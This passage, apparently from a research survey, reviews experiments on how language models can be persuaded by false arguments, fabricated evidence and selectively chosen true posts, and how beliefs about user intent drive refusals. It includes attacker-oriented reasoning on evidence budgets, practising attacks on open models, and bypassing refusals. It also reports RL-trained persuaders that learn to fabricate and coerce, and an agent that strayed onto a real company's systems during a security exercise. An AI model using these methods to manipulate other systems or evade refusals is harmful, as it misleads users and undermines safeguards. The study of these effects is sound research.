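One of the open models, Qwen3.8-27B, overreacted to new tosses when the prompt presented the old ones as a record and underreacted to the same new tosses when it presented the old ones as a summary. When the researchers asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, the model treated the record as if it were 38 tosses and the summary as if it were 151. The new tosses therefore made up about 30% of its estimate after the record and only 10% after the summary. Several models also moved about twice as far when the prompt stated the 16 new tosses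 as a count, rather than listing them one by one.

For three open models, the difference nearly disappeared when they reasoned first and wrote out the counts. They then gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether the prompt presented them as a summary or a record. Among the commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also weighed both forms at close to 64, but GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the record. The best current models may therefore leave a sender little to exploit in simple counting problems, although these results don't show that they weigh news reports or product reviews equally well.

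### How the experimenter reads the belief

Experiments disagree partly because they count different things as a change of belief. In *DERELAB*, the models answered a main question and also said whether each new fact strengthened or weakened the claim. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95% of the defeating facts as weakening, but answered the main question correctly after only 20% of them. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85% and 15%. Both models would therefore appear to understand the evidence if an experimenter recorded only the labels, but to ignore it if the experimenter recorded only the answers.

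The order of the two questions also affected the results. When the models had to label the fact before answering the main question, Qwen3-32B's gap between supporting and defeating facts grew from 67 to 82 points. A Gemma 4 model, one of the few that had shown no gap on this task, now had a 26-point gap.

A small change in wording can alter how firmly a model seems to hold an estimate. Qwen3.5-397B, the largest model that Li and colleagues tested, gave a summary of 64 tosses a weight of 9 when asked about the next hundred tosses and 25 when asked about the next one. The correct weight is 64 for both questions.

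A model's stated confidence can also mislead if the model is free to change its answer. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with helpful or misleading passages. On science questions, misleading passages lowered GPT-4o's confidence from 92.5% to 87.5%, and helpful ones raised it to 98.6%. But on maths problems, misleading passages raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. The model states its confidence in whatever answer it gives after reading the passage, so that confidence can rise because the model has accepted a misleading passage. The number therefore does not show how the model weighed the evidence against its first answer.

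### Guessing the direction of the error

The conditions only roughly predict the direction of the error. The table lists the tendencies the experiments support, most of which are based on one or two studies.

| Condition | Likely error | Main evidence | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive evidence arriving bit by bit | Overreaction in both directions | Biology benchmark, Ilanyan and Jain | Models trained for the task |
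| A conclusive fact against an answer already given | Underreaction | Sadhu and colleagues | Qwen3-32B with reasoning |
| An earlier estimate in the context | Too close to the earlier estimate | Zeng and Zhang | False histories mostly fail on newer models |
| A long record, then new observations | Overreaction to the new ones | Li and colleagues | Models that write out the counts |
| A summary, then new observations | Either | Li and colleagues | Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 |

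A sender who guesses wrong about how a model weighs new evidence may need far more of it than planned. Suppose Qwen3.8-27B thinks a coin has a 50% chance of heads, and a sender wants to raise that to 60% by showing it tosses that are three-quarters heads. A model that updated correctly and had already seen 64 tosses would need about 43 more. If the weights that Li and colleagues measured hold for longer runs, Qwen3.8-27B would need about 25 if it had seen the earlier tosses as a full record, and about 100 if it had seen them as a summary.

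Getting the asymmetry backwards is worse, because evidence intended to weaken an answer can strengthen it. In the earlier example of alternating evidence, a receiver that always gave double weight to evidence against its first answer fell from 90% to 6% after ten balanced pairs. A receiver that gave such evidence half weight would instead gain 0.25 in log-odds from each pair and end at 99%.

Unlike a user, someone writing a web page cannot adjust to the assistant's replies. Testing the same model beforehand would not show the writer what the assistant will already have concluded, or whether it will see the earlier evidence in full or in summary. The writer's safest choice is to use evidence strong enough to persuade an assistant that updates correctly, or stronger evidence if the assistant may be slow to revise, but the writer then gives up most of the advantage that a bias could offer. In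 the prosecutor's example, relying on weaker evidence was worthwhile only if overreaction was at least 76% likely. These experiments do not justify that much confidence that an unfamiliar assistant will overreact in an unknown context.

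## Experiments with false arguments and repeated pressure

A persuader who is free to lie can invent evidence that looks as strong as they want. An early test of this, *The Earth is Flat because* (2024), introduced Farm, a dataset that pairs factual questions with persuasive misinformation. It found that models could easily be persuaded over a conversation to abandon facts they had first stated correctly. Later experiments added true arguments for comparison, turn-by-turn records, fabricated evidence and specially trained persuaders.

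Many of these experiments report a flip rate, the share of correct answers that a model gives up. This rate alone cannot show whether the model gave the argument too much weight or just trusted a liar. Researchers could distinguish the two in the latitude task because the prompt stated the adviser's accuracy, but the main experiments with liars gave no such figure.

### True and false persuasion compared

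*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) came closest to a control by including a persuader who is right. The researchers used their framework, DuET-PD, to test GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and seven small open models on 650 exam questions from professional fields and about 470 safety questions with one safe answer each. The persuader argued for a plausible wrong option if the model's first answer was right, and for the right option if it was wrong. Each conversation had three persuasive messages. After each message, the researchers asked the question again but kept the repeated question and its answer out of the conversation history.

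On the exam questions, the persuader corrected 93% of wrong answers on average and overturned 79% of right ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 85% and 51%. Tan and colleagues also report that GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 27% under misleading persuasion, but that figure includes questions it answered wrong before the persuasion began.

The gap between 93% and 79% could arise even if the models did not recognise the false arguments. Models are usually less sure of the answers they get wrong, so equally strong messages should overturn more of them. On a two-option question, a message with a likelihood ratio of 3 against the model's answer lowers confidence of 60% to 33%, which changes the answer, but lowers confidence of 80% only to 57%. The gap also cannot show whether the models update asymmetrically, because every message, true or false, contradicted the model's first answer, so there was no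 supporting evidence to compare with.

Because each question received only one kind of persuasion, the two conditions together describe a single sender who always disagrees with the model's first answer and tells the truth whenever that answer is wrong. Based on the reported rates, the table shows how accurate each model was after hearing this sender, and how accurate it would have been if it had ignored the sender or always given in.

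| Questions and model | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned | Accuracy if it ignored the sender | Accuracy if it always gave in | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam, GPT-4o | 85% | 51% | 56% | 44% | 65% |
| Exam, GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 71% | 43% | 57% | 67% |
| Exam, Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 97% | 37% | 63% | 63% |
| Safety, GPT-4o | 26% | 12% | 85% | 15% | 78% |
| Safety, GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 24% | 75% | 25% | 73% |
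| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 72% | 94% | 72% | 28% | 24% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave up 97% of its right answers on the exam questions, but deferring to the sender still raised its accuracy from 37% to 63%. Its own answers were wrong so often that the sender was right 63% of the time. Under Bayes' rule, a model should defer to a better-informed source, although Llama had no information about the sender's record. GPT-4o did better on these questions than it would have by always deferring or never deferring, so it was responding to more than the sender's disagreement. An attacker would send only the false messages, and a model that defers as readily as Llama has almost no protection against them.

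On the safety questions, Llama-3.1-8B did worse than if it had always given in to the persuader, because it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. Five of the seven open models shared this pattern. Ordinary trust in the persuader would explain this pattern only if these models were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

Tan and colleagues also found that newer versions of three open models gave up more right answers on the safety questions than older versions did, and they suggest that training has made models more sycophantic. Results from the corrective condition complicate this explanation, because two of the newer models also corrected more of their wrong answers. The newer Qwen model gave up 75% of its right answers, up from 44%, and corrected 66% of its wrong ones, up from 33%. The newer Mistral model changed in the same way, so both had become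 easier to persuade with both true and false arguments. Only the newer Llama model became more vulnerable to false arguments and less open to true ones.

### How much the argument adds

The persuader in DuET-PD opened every message by naming its preferred answer. In one version it added nothing else, and in six others it added an appeal to logic, evidence, authority, experts, positive emotion or negative emotion. Repetition alone overturned 32% of the two GPT models' correct answers, while appeals to evidence, the most effective kind of argument, overturned 41%. In the open models, repetition alone overturned 76%, and no kind of argument did better. Emotional appeals were the least effective there, at about 66%.

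For the GPT models, adding evidence raised the success rate of false claims by 9 points and of true ones by 8, although true claims had less room to improve because repeating them without evidence already corrected 78% of wrong answers. The models therefore seem to have told true claims from false ones mainly by what they already knew, with little help from the quality of the argument. Bare assertion also had a large effect, as in the latitude task, where an adviser no better than a coin flip still changed many answers.

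*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) used a different kind of test, comparing models' judgements of belief change with verified cases of arguments that had or had not persuaded people. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and to whether the argument stayed on topic. They gave less weight to novelty and emotional engagement, which fits the weakness of emotional appeals. A persuader who fakes credentials or sources exploits the extra weight these models give to signs of credibility.

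### When answers give way

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested six models on 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and hate speech, and recorded the turn at which each answer changed. GPT-4o wrote the persuasive messages. In a quarter of the conversations, the persuader repeated a false claim four times. In the rest, it stated the claim and then gave three different made-up arguments for it, all of one type. After each turn, the researchers used a separate prompt to ask for a one-word answer, which they kept out of the conversation.

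Of the answers that changed, 62% changed on the first turn and 91% had changed by the second. Fewer unchanged answers remained on later turns, so a better measure is the share of those remaining answers that changed on each turn. The table shows this share, calculated from the counts for runs in which the models also rated their confidence.

| Turn | Right answers still held before it | Gave way, all six models | Gave way, GPT-4o-mini | Gave way, Llama 3.3-70B |
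|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,075 | 42% | 7% | 55% |
| 2 | 11,139 | 34% | 18% | 57% |
| 3 | 7,366 | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| 4 | 6,606 | 6% | 5% | 3% |

Most of the persuasion happened in the first two turns. The first turn contained only an assertion, and the second usually added the first argument. The second and third arguments had little further effect. GPT-4o-mini, the most resistant of the six models, resisted the bare assertion much better than the later messages, so being limited to one short message would hinder a sender more with it than with the other models.

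The decline after the second turn has two possible explanations. The models may have treated later messages from the same speaker as adding little new information, as they should. Or each message may have been equally persuasive, with only the firmest answers left by the third turn. The confidence ratings give some support to both. GPT-4o-mini's average confidence in the answers it never gave up hardly changed, from 4.56 to 4.48 out of 5. For the answers it gave up on the fourth turn, confidence had already fallen from 4.34 to 3.90 by the third, so the effect of the pressure did accumulate for a small number of answers.

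These flip rates have no corrective condition for comparison, and some may reflect weak priors. Huang and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence, but a smaller model may have been far less sure of the same answers. This could explain why answers to medical questions were the easiest to overturn. After four turns of persuasion with no added tactics, GPT-4o-mini kept its answer on 84% of general questions but only 43% of medical ones. Llama 3.3-70B kept its answer on 45% and 13%, respectively.

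If the models gave in because they trusted the speaker, changing the speaker's status should have affected their resistance. When the prompt gave the persuader a supervisory role, Llama 3.3-70B's resistance on general questions fell from 45% to 32%, but Mistral 7B's rose from 9% to 27% and GPT-4o-mini's barely changed. A supervisor has power over the model but doesn't necessarily know more about the question. Shapira and colleagues instead varied the source's credibility and found large, orderly effects.

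Asking the models to rate their confidence lowered average resistance in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. GPT-4o-mini's resistance on hate speech questions fell from 88% to 62%, while Mistral 7B's on general questions rose by 36 points. A flip rate measured with confidence ratings may therefore differ from one measured without them.

Repetition can have a much smaller effect when the claim is plainly false. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes tests on seven models in which a user kept insisting on claims such as that a square has five sides. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of replies affirmed the false claim, and some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it. The asymmetric rule does not predict this switching, because once a receiver has accepted the claim, the next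 repetition supports its current answer and should keep it from switching back. Random variation between replies is a more likely cause.

### Fabricated evidence

*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu et al., 2026) tested models with false evidence that was hard to disprove. For its MisBelief framework, GPT-4.1 turned 1,600 news articles into 4,800 false claims at three levels of difficulty. The hard claims stayed close to the real article but changed or left out something important. GPT-4.1 then wrote three pieces of supporting evidence for each claim and revised them over five rounds, using criticism from another copy of itself.

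The target model received the claim and the three finished pieces of evidence in a single prompt, without seeing the revisions. The rounds of revision therefore show how the quality of the evidence affects a model, not how a longer conversation does. The model rated its belief in each claim from 1 to 5, and since these claims were false, a score of 3 or below counted as correct.

| Evidence for hard claims | GPT-5, average belief | GPT-5, correct | Qwen-turbo with reasoning, correct | Qwen-turbo without reasoning, correct |
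|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.94 | 95.3% | 95.5% | 97.9% |
| First draft | 1.72 | 99.0% | 94.4% | 95.5% |
| After one round | 3.57 | 38.8% | 43.4% | 69.5% |
| After three rounds | 3.91 | 25.6% | 29.4% | 55.0% |
| After five rounds | 3.97 | 24.6% | 29.1% | 52.0% |

The first drafts made GPT-5 slightly more sceptical. This can be sensible, because a true news story usually has better support than a few vague comments. The first round of revision then caused most of the harm. The average piece of evidence grew from 23 words to 42, and the share of pieces that named one of five major news organisations rose from under 1% to 17%. After five rounds, that share reached 28%.

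A reader who believed that a major news organisation had reported these things should think the claims more likely. If a score of 1 means 0% and a score of 5 means 100%, GPT-5's average belief in the hard claims rose from about 24% to 74%. A correct updater would make the same change given evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 9, which is not extreme for three detailed reports taken at face value. This is only a rough guide, because the scores are not really probabilities. Two misinformation experts, who judged a sample without looking anything up, rated 89.5% of the pieces at least moderately credible. The simplest explanation is that GPT-5 trusted false reports that people also found believable.

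The prompt may have encouraged this trust, since it asked for a judgement based on the evidence provided, all of which favoured the claim. Wan and colleagues did not test the same kind of evidence on true claims, so there is no way to know whether the models moved too far or would have responded just as strongly to genuine reports.

Reasoning made Qwen-turbo easier to deceive. The model did about equally well with and without reasoning when the evidence was weak or absent, but after three rounds of revision it rejected only 29% of the hard claims with reasoning, compared with 55% without it. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models give more weight to whether the evidence is coherent than to whether it is true. Reasoning made the model more responsive to apparently strong evidence, which is an advantage when the evidence is genuine.

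A single piece of evidence from the third round raised GPT-5's belief score by 85%, and each further piece added less than the one before. The models do not appear to show full correlation neglect, which would mean treating every piece as equally new. However, a five-point scale would also leave less room for later pieces to raise the score.

The false evidence changed GPT-5's advice less often than its beliefs. Wan and colleagues took 800 claims that GPT-5 had rejected before seeing the evidence but accepted afterwards, and asked it related practical questions, such as whether to get vaccinated. Its advice changed in 29% of cases. A sender may therefore change what an assistant believes without changing what it recommends.

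### Persuaders trained by reinforcement learning

The persuaders described so far used prepared messages. A persuader can also be trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many messages, is rewarded for those that work and is adjusted to produce more like them. Kim and Cho's *GOODLIAR* describes an early example, a system called GoodLiar that was trained to write deceptive arguments against basic truths, including mathematical ones.

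Training a model to persuade can teach it to lie without being told to. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded small Qwen3 models only for how far they shifted a receiver's belief. Against a receiver with a stubborn profile, the average shift rose from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model and from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model. On cases from the Old Bailey, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. The models also used more coercive language, and the same behaviors appeared in other settings.

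By the end of training, the persuader used false information more often against a stubborn receiver (a rate of nearly 1.0) than against a neutral one (0.73). In the earlier prosecutor example, a judge who underreacted got better evidence, because the prosecutor had to report whatever the investigation found. A sender who can invent findings has an easier way to overcome resistance, so underreacting does not bring the receiver the same benefit.

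The increase in fabrication also suggests that the receiver's misplaced trust is easier to find than a bias in how it weighs evidence. The training rewarded any method that persuaded the receiver, including timing and careful selection of true facts, and fabrication was among the methods that grew most. But this does not prove that misplaced trust is always the larger weakness, because a small model may learn to lie before it learns to exploit a subtle bias.

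A persuader trained against one model can also persuade others. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trained a persuader against Qwen3-14B, with rewards based on estimates of the target's beliefs during the conversation. Qwen3-14B accepted the persuader's case 52% of the time. Without further training against them, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted it 75% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted it 45% of the time. The trained persuader beat every persuader that relied on prompting alone, against every model it faced. An attacker could practise on an open model before approaching a commercial one, but the 30-point spread means that success against the practice model is a poor guide to success against a particular target. These rates also don't measure deception, since a model may be right to accept a good case.

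### Results for newer models

These experiments provide limited evidence about the leading assistants of late 2026. Tan and colleagues tested GPT-4o and older open models. Huang and colleagues tested no frontier models. MisBelief's strongest target was GPT-5, which dates from 2025. GPT-5.6 Luna is more recent, but its 75% acceptance rate does not come from a matched test of true and false arguments.

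The choice of persuader also matters, so *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) introduces a framework that evaluates both how well models persuade and how easily they are persuaded. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reports results for pairs of newer models in multi-agent systems. In one experiment, the estimated effect of persuasion was exactly zero in seven pairings where the target was Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 Mini. The standard errors were also zero, which suggests that the outcome never varied. The persuasion in this task may have been too easy to resist, in which case the experiment cannot show how these models would respond to a stronger persuader.

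Gemma 4-31B, an open model, was less stable. Gemini 3.1's estimated effect on it was +0.67 in one experiment, +0.48 in another and −0.30 in a third, so a persuader that moved the model in its favour in one setting could have the opposite effect in another.

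## Experiments with true but selected evidence

A sender who never lies can still choose which facts to show a model, how to word them and what order to put them in, so checking each statement for accuracy will not expose the sender. The prosecutor in the earlier example is one such sender, and someone running a campaign of accurate posts on social media is another.

### Rumours built from true posts

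Two papers from the same group test this directly. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, January 2026) presented the attack, and *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, November 2026) added controls. Both papers report the same success rates for each model and event, so the second is not an independent replication.

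The material comes from real Twitter conversations about six news events of 2014 and 2015, such as the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Sydney café siege. The evidence consisted of posts labelled as true or non-rumours. The sender's target claims were rumours labelled false or unverified, so some may have been true.

Copies of GPT-4.1-mini turned the true material into short series of posts that hinted at a rumour without stating it as fact, and checked each post against the record. A target model read one series and gave its account of what had happened. It then saw the rumour for the first time and judged whether the posts supported it.

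Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku accepted the most (91.5%) and Claude 4.5 Haiku the fewest (42.4%). In the GPT-4.1 family, acceptance fell as model size increased, from 85.5% for the smallest model to 65.9% for the largest. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier.

The November paper lists 1,090 rumours, but its rates, though high, are probably based on far fewer. For example, it includes 126 rumours about Vladimir Putin's absence from public view, which at five runs each would mean 630 runs per model. But most models' rates for this event are multiples of 1/30, which is what six rumours at five runs each would give. The same calculation across all six events suggests a total of 158 rumours, the size of the deduplicated set used in the paper's later tests.

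Hu and colleagues checked that the posts caused the acceptance by asking three small open models about those 158 rumours with and without the posts. The table shows how often each model called a rumour true.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No posts, answering from general knowledge | 5.8% | 6.3% | 19.8% |
| No posts, asked to judge the evidence | 0.4% | 0.0% | 5.5% |
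| Posts with real names | 57.2% | 60.3% | 89.0% |
| Same posts with fictional names | 57.2% | 59.1% | 87.8% |
| New posts written from evidence with fictional names | 36.9% | 37.3% | 64.1% |

Swapping the names made almost no difference, so the models were not just recalling familiar stories. The new posts were 20 to 25 points less effective, and putting the real names back did not restore the effect. An attack's success therefore depends heavily on which posts it uses.

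The order of the posts mattered less than theories of timing might suggest. On the Charlie Hebdo rumours, acceptance was 77.0% with the full procedure, 69.7% without the step that arranged the posts, and 26.8% when a single prompt replaced the whole procedure.

### True fragments and what they jointly support

In *Lying with Truths*, evidence has "local truth" if each fragment agrees with the record. It is a "global lie" if the fragments together make a false account seem more probable to the receiver than the true one. In one example, posts placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet near the start of the Charlie Hebdo attack and later reported his death. A model concluded that he was the first victim, although no post gave the order of the deaths.

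The November paper uses a stricter test, under which fragments support a claim only if they prove it. Accepting any of the rumours therefore counts as a mistake, even though under Bayes' rule evidence can make a claim probable without proving it. In another example, the posts reported that a Germanwings flight had vanished from radar and mentioned a time of 9:39 UTC. A model concluded that the flight had vanished at 9:39, which is a reasonable guess. The models had to answer "true" or "false", so one that was only 60% convinced would count as deceived.

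Weak hints can quickly add up to such a belief. Without any posts, Qwen2.5-7B gave the rumours an average probability of 6.5%. Raising a belief from there to 50% takes a combined likelihood ratio of about 14. Seven posts can supply that if each has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 and the reader treats them as independent. Here a single sender had chosen all the posts, so treating them as a fair sample from unconnected people would be unsound.

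The most likely failure is therefore that the model wrongly trusted how the posts reached it. The experiments cannot confirm this because they do not calculate how much correct updating would have changed the model's beliefs. They also cannot show asymmetric updating, because no model saw equally strong evidence against the rumours.

Hu and colleagues also built series of posts around 80 true claims by the same method. At least one post established the claim by itself in 38.8% of these series, compared with 6.3% of the rumour series. Readers therefore had to infer most of the true claims too, and a model that rejected every unstated connection would reject many of them. Hu and colleagues report accuracy for true claims and rumours combined, so readers can't tell how often the models accepted the true ones.

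A test in artificial worlds, where the facts were known exactly, gives some idea of how well models distinguish proof from suggestion. When the posts together proved a claim, the three models in the table accepted it 96% to 100% of the time. The two Qwen models accepted rumours much less often than this, and Llama only slightly less often, but the two sets of material differ too much for a close comparison.

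Belief in a rumour did not usually depend on a single post. Across six open models, removing the post that, read alone, most raised a model's belief reversed about 26% of the verdicts that had favoured the rumour, compared with 8% for a random post. Adding that post to ordinary reports about the same event had no consistent effect on belief. However, those reports covered 251 claims and the attacks only 37, so many of the added posts may have had little to do with the claim being judged.

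*Lying with Truths* concludes that stronger reasoning makes models easier to mislead. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised acceptance by 3.1 points in Qwen2.5-7B and by 4.7 or 6.8 points in a 7B DeepSeek model, depending on which of the two papers' baselines is right. Both effects are small and come from small models, and the larger GPT-4.1 models were more resistant than the smaller ones.

### How the conclusions passed to other agents

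Both papers also tested whether a second stage of review would catch the errors. Five copies of a model read the same posts, and either a majority vote or a judge model then decided whether the rumour was true. The judge saw the original posts and the five reports, including their reasons and confidence. Majority voting accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the model family, and the judge accepted 57.7% to 69.5%.

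Voting could not help much, because all five readers had seen the same selected evidence and tended to make the same mistake. A judge that counted their agreement as five independent confirmations would be committing correlation neglect.

*Lying with Truths* predicts that the reports will convince a downstream agent more than the posts alone would, but the results show no sign of this. The judge, a 14B DeepSeek model, had accepted 76.8% of the rumours when it read the posts itself as one of the 14 target models. It accepted a smaller share as a judge, so review removed some errors but let most through. The risk may be greater when the next agent sees only the conclusions, but neither paper tested a judge that couldn't see the posts.

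### When the model sees both sides

A sender often cannot keep opposing evidence out of the context. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested how models handle evidence that points both ways, although no sender had chosen that evidence. Four judges read 150 claims with evidence that annotators had labelled as conflicting, and could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. The main prompt explained in detail when to answer "conflicting" and gave three examples, while a neutral prompt only named and briefly defined the four options. The last column covers 35 other claims with insufficient evidence.

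| Judge | One-sided verdict on conflicting evidence, detailed prompt | Same, neutral prompt | One-sided verdict on insufficient evidence, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% | 28.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% | 20.0% |

The judges had often detected the conflict. Xu showed them the same evidence in a fresh context and asked whether it contained material support and material refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra reported both for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. The other two judges failed a check on whether the question worked for them, so their answers are hard to interpret.

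Asking the judges to list the evidence on each side before deciding helped only partly. GPT-5.6 Terra gave 17 fewer one-sided verdicts on claims with conflicting evidence, but wrongly answered "conflicting" on 11 more of the 100 claims where the evidence pointed one way. In 18 of its 27 remaining one-sided verdicts, it had listed evidence for the other side.

A one-sided verdict on mixed evidence can be correct, because opposing items don't necessarily cancel out. A likelihood ratio of 20 against a claim and one of 2 for it combine to give 10 against. In one example, the claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged use of N95 masks by patients with lung disease. A panel of three older models answered "refuted" with 96% confidence.

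The labels are also uncertain. Two people reviewed 20 of the claims and agreed on only ten of the labels. They never picked the same claim as one where the conflict should stand.

The results suggest that opposing evidence in the context does not always prevent a one-sided verdict, but they do not show how a sender could make the judge choose the sender's side. Testing the attack beforehand might not show this either, because gpt-oss-120b gave the same verdict on only 78% of claims across two hosting services.

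### Bayesian persuasion between models

None of these experiments compared the sender with the theoretical optimum. Two others started from Bayesian persuasion. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* had a sender argue for claims taken from online debates and similar sources, and the receiver rated its support for each claim from 1 to 7. The paper used reinforcement learning to train a small sender, Llama-3.2-3B, against one of the receivers, Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the average rise in support after three rounds.

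| Receiver | Llama-3.2-3B before training | Llama-3.2-3B after training | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.21 | +0.38 | +1.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.80 | +0.86 | +1.06 |
| Mistral-7B | +1.34 | +1.67 | +1.81 |

Training the sender helped against all three receivers, including the two it had not practised on. But the receiver could matter more than the sender's skill. The untrained 3B model moved Mistral further than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama. With a single message, DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama by only 0.23 points.

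The paper reports a qualitative match with theory. Gains tended to be larger when the receiver already gave the claim a medium or high probability, and stronger senders varied their messages more from round to round. The paper does not calculate the best possible gain or how close any sender came to it.

If ratings track belief evenly along the scale, the average rating of a receiver that updates correctly and understands the sender's strategy can rise by at most one point. Its average belief cannot rise, but rounding to whole numbers can raise its average rating. Several of the gains exceed one point, so if the assumption about the scale holds, those receivers either weighed the arguments wrongly or failed to allow for a sender who always argued for the same side.

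In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared language models acting as senders with a computed optimum. In one game, a professor wants every student hired, but an employer wants only the strong ones, who make up a third of the class. The professor's best scheme is to recommend all the strong students and half of the weak ones. The other games were a version of the prosecutor's problem and one about where police patrol. An algorithm repeatedly searched for better prompts for the sender and the receiver.

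The senders came fairly close to the optimum when the algorithm reduced each message to one of two signals, such as "recommend" or "do not recommend". After ten iterations, exploitability, a measure of how much the two sides could still gain by changing strategy, had fallen to about 0.1 in games where most successes are worth 1. The senders did slightly worse with free-form letters and speeches. No exact optimum was available for comparison in the version with several stages.

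These senders could make false statements; for example, the professor could describe a weak student as strong. The receiver differed from a biased assistant because the algorithm kept improving the receiver's responses too. The result shows that models can find near-optimal schemes for simple games, but not that they can exploit a receiver's updating errors.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies measured how a model misweights evidence and then used the measurements to choose what to show it. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, but its method exploits the effect of framing on a receiver's prior rather than a bias in updating. In its theory, a sender first picks a framing, such as an advertising slogan, which sets the receiver's prior. The sender then chooses a signalling scheme, and the receiver updates on the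 signals by Bayes' rule. A language model estimates what prior each slogan would produce in human customers, and a standard solver finds the best scheme for that prior.

Dütting and colleagues also prove that a small error in the estimated prior can sharply change the sender's payoff if the signalling scheme is fixed, but that the payoff changes smoothly if the sender chooses the best scheme for each framing.

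The central experiment on exploiting asymmetric updating is therefore missing. It would measure how a model responds to opposing and supporting evidence on one set of questions, then use the results to design a signalling scheme for another set. If the model overreacted as much as the judge with k = 2.58, fitting the scheme to the bias should raise the prosecutor's success rate from 60% to 79%. The prompt would have to describe the scheme accurately, or any gain could come from misplaced trust.

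### Deployed assistants

Nobody appears to have documented a case of someone steering a deployed assistant with true but selected evidence. Hu and colleagues name two products that summarise social media posts, Grok Bot on X and Reddit's AI search, but they tested their method only in simulation. They also cite an incident reported by Anthropic, in which a Claude agent mistook a real company for part of an authorised cybersecurity exercise. The company's name resembled that of the fictional target, and the agent could reach the company's systems from the exercise network. The agent drew a false conclusion from these two true facts, but nobody had arranged them to mislead it.

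The simulations gave the sender an advantage that few real senders have. The target model read only the sender's posts, usually about seven, and the method excluded any source post that stated the rumour outright. An assistant that searches the web might also find a plain denial, an official statement or someone asking where the rumour came from.

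## Whether refusals shift like beliefs

Most of the experiments so far tried to change a model's answer to a question, whereas a jailbreak tries to overcome a refusal. A refusal is an action, not a claim, so errors in weighing evidence affect it only if it depends on something the model believes.

### Refusal as a judgement about the user

A question about the lethal dose of a medicine could come from a nurse or a poisoner. If a model refuses to answer because it thinks misuse is too likely, evidence about the user's purpose should sometimes change its decision.

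Suppose, with invented values, that helping an honest user is worth 1 and helping a malicious one is worth -20. The model should help only if the odds of malice are below 1 to 20. If it starts with a 10% chance of malice, or odds of 1 to 9, it needs evidence of honesty with a likelihood ratio above 20/9, or about 2.2. A model that counted this evidence twice would need a ratio of only about 1.5.

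Now suppose the harm from misuse is set at a million and the model starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of malice. To justify helping, it would need evidence of good intent with a likelihood ratio of about 1,000. A user's unverified assurance has a ratio close to 1, because a malicious user can give the same assurance. A model that updated correctly would therefore refuse whatever the user said, and an observer might think it was following a fixed rule. If a model gave in to the assurance, its error would probably be misplaced trust rather than overweighting.

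A model's view of its user appears to affect its refusals. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained a small component to read a model's beliefs about its user from its internal activity and to write altered beliefs back. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model's belief about the user's intent predicted with 88% accuracy whether it would refuse, across 390 prompts. Shifting that belief from malicious towards benign, without changing the requests, reduced refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 62%. Altering the model's belief about the user's gender had no more effect than a random change of the same size.

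Refusals levelled off instead of falling to zero, so apparent intent only partly determined whether the model refused. The researchers may also have changed more than apparent intent, because the direction for benign intent inside the model was nearly the same as those for trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a friendly manner. They edited the model's internal activity, which an ordinary user cannot do, so the experiment doesn't show that arguments can produce the same change.

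### A model of belief dynamics

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes that text in the context acts as evidence about which behaviour a model should adopt. The study tested this with yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. Each context held up to 128 earlier questions, all answered in line with one trait, such as narcissism. The researchers measured the probability that the model's next answer would also fit that trait. They combined this with activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity to push it towards a behaviour.

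Their formula is:

log-odds of the new behaviour = b + γ × N^(1−α) + a × m

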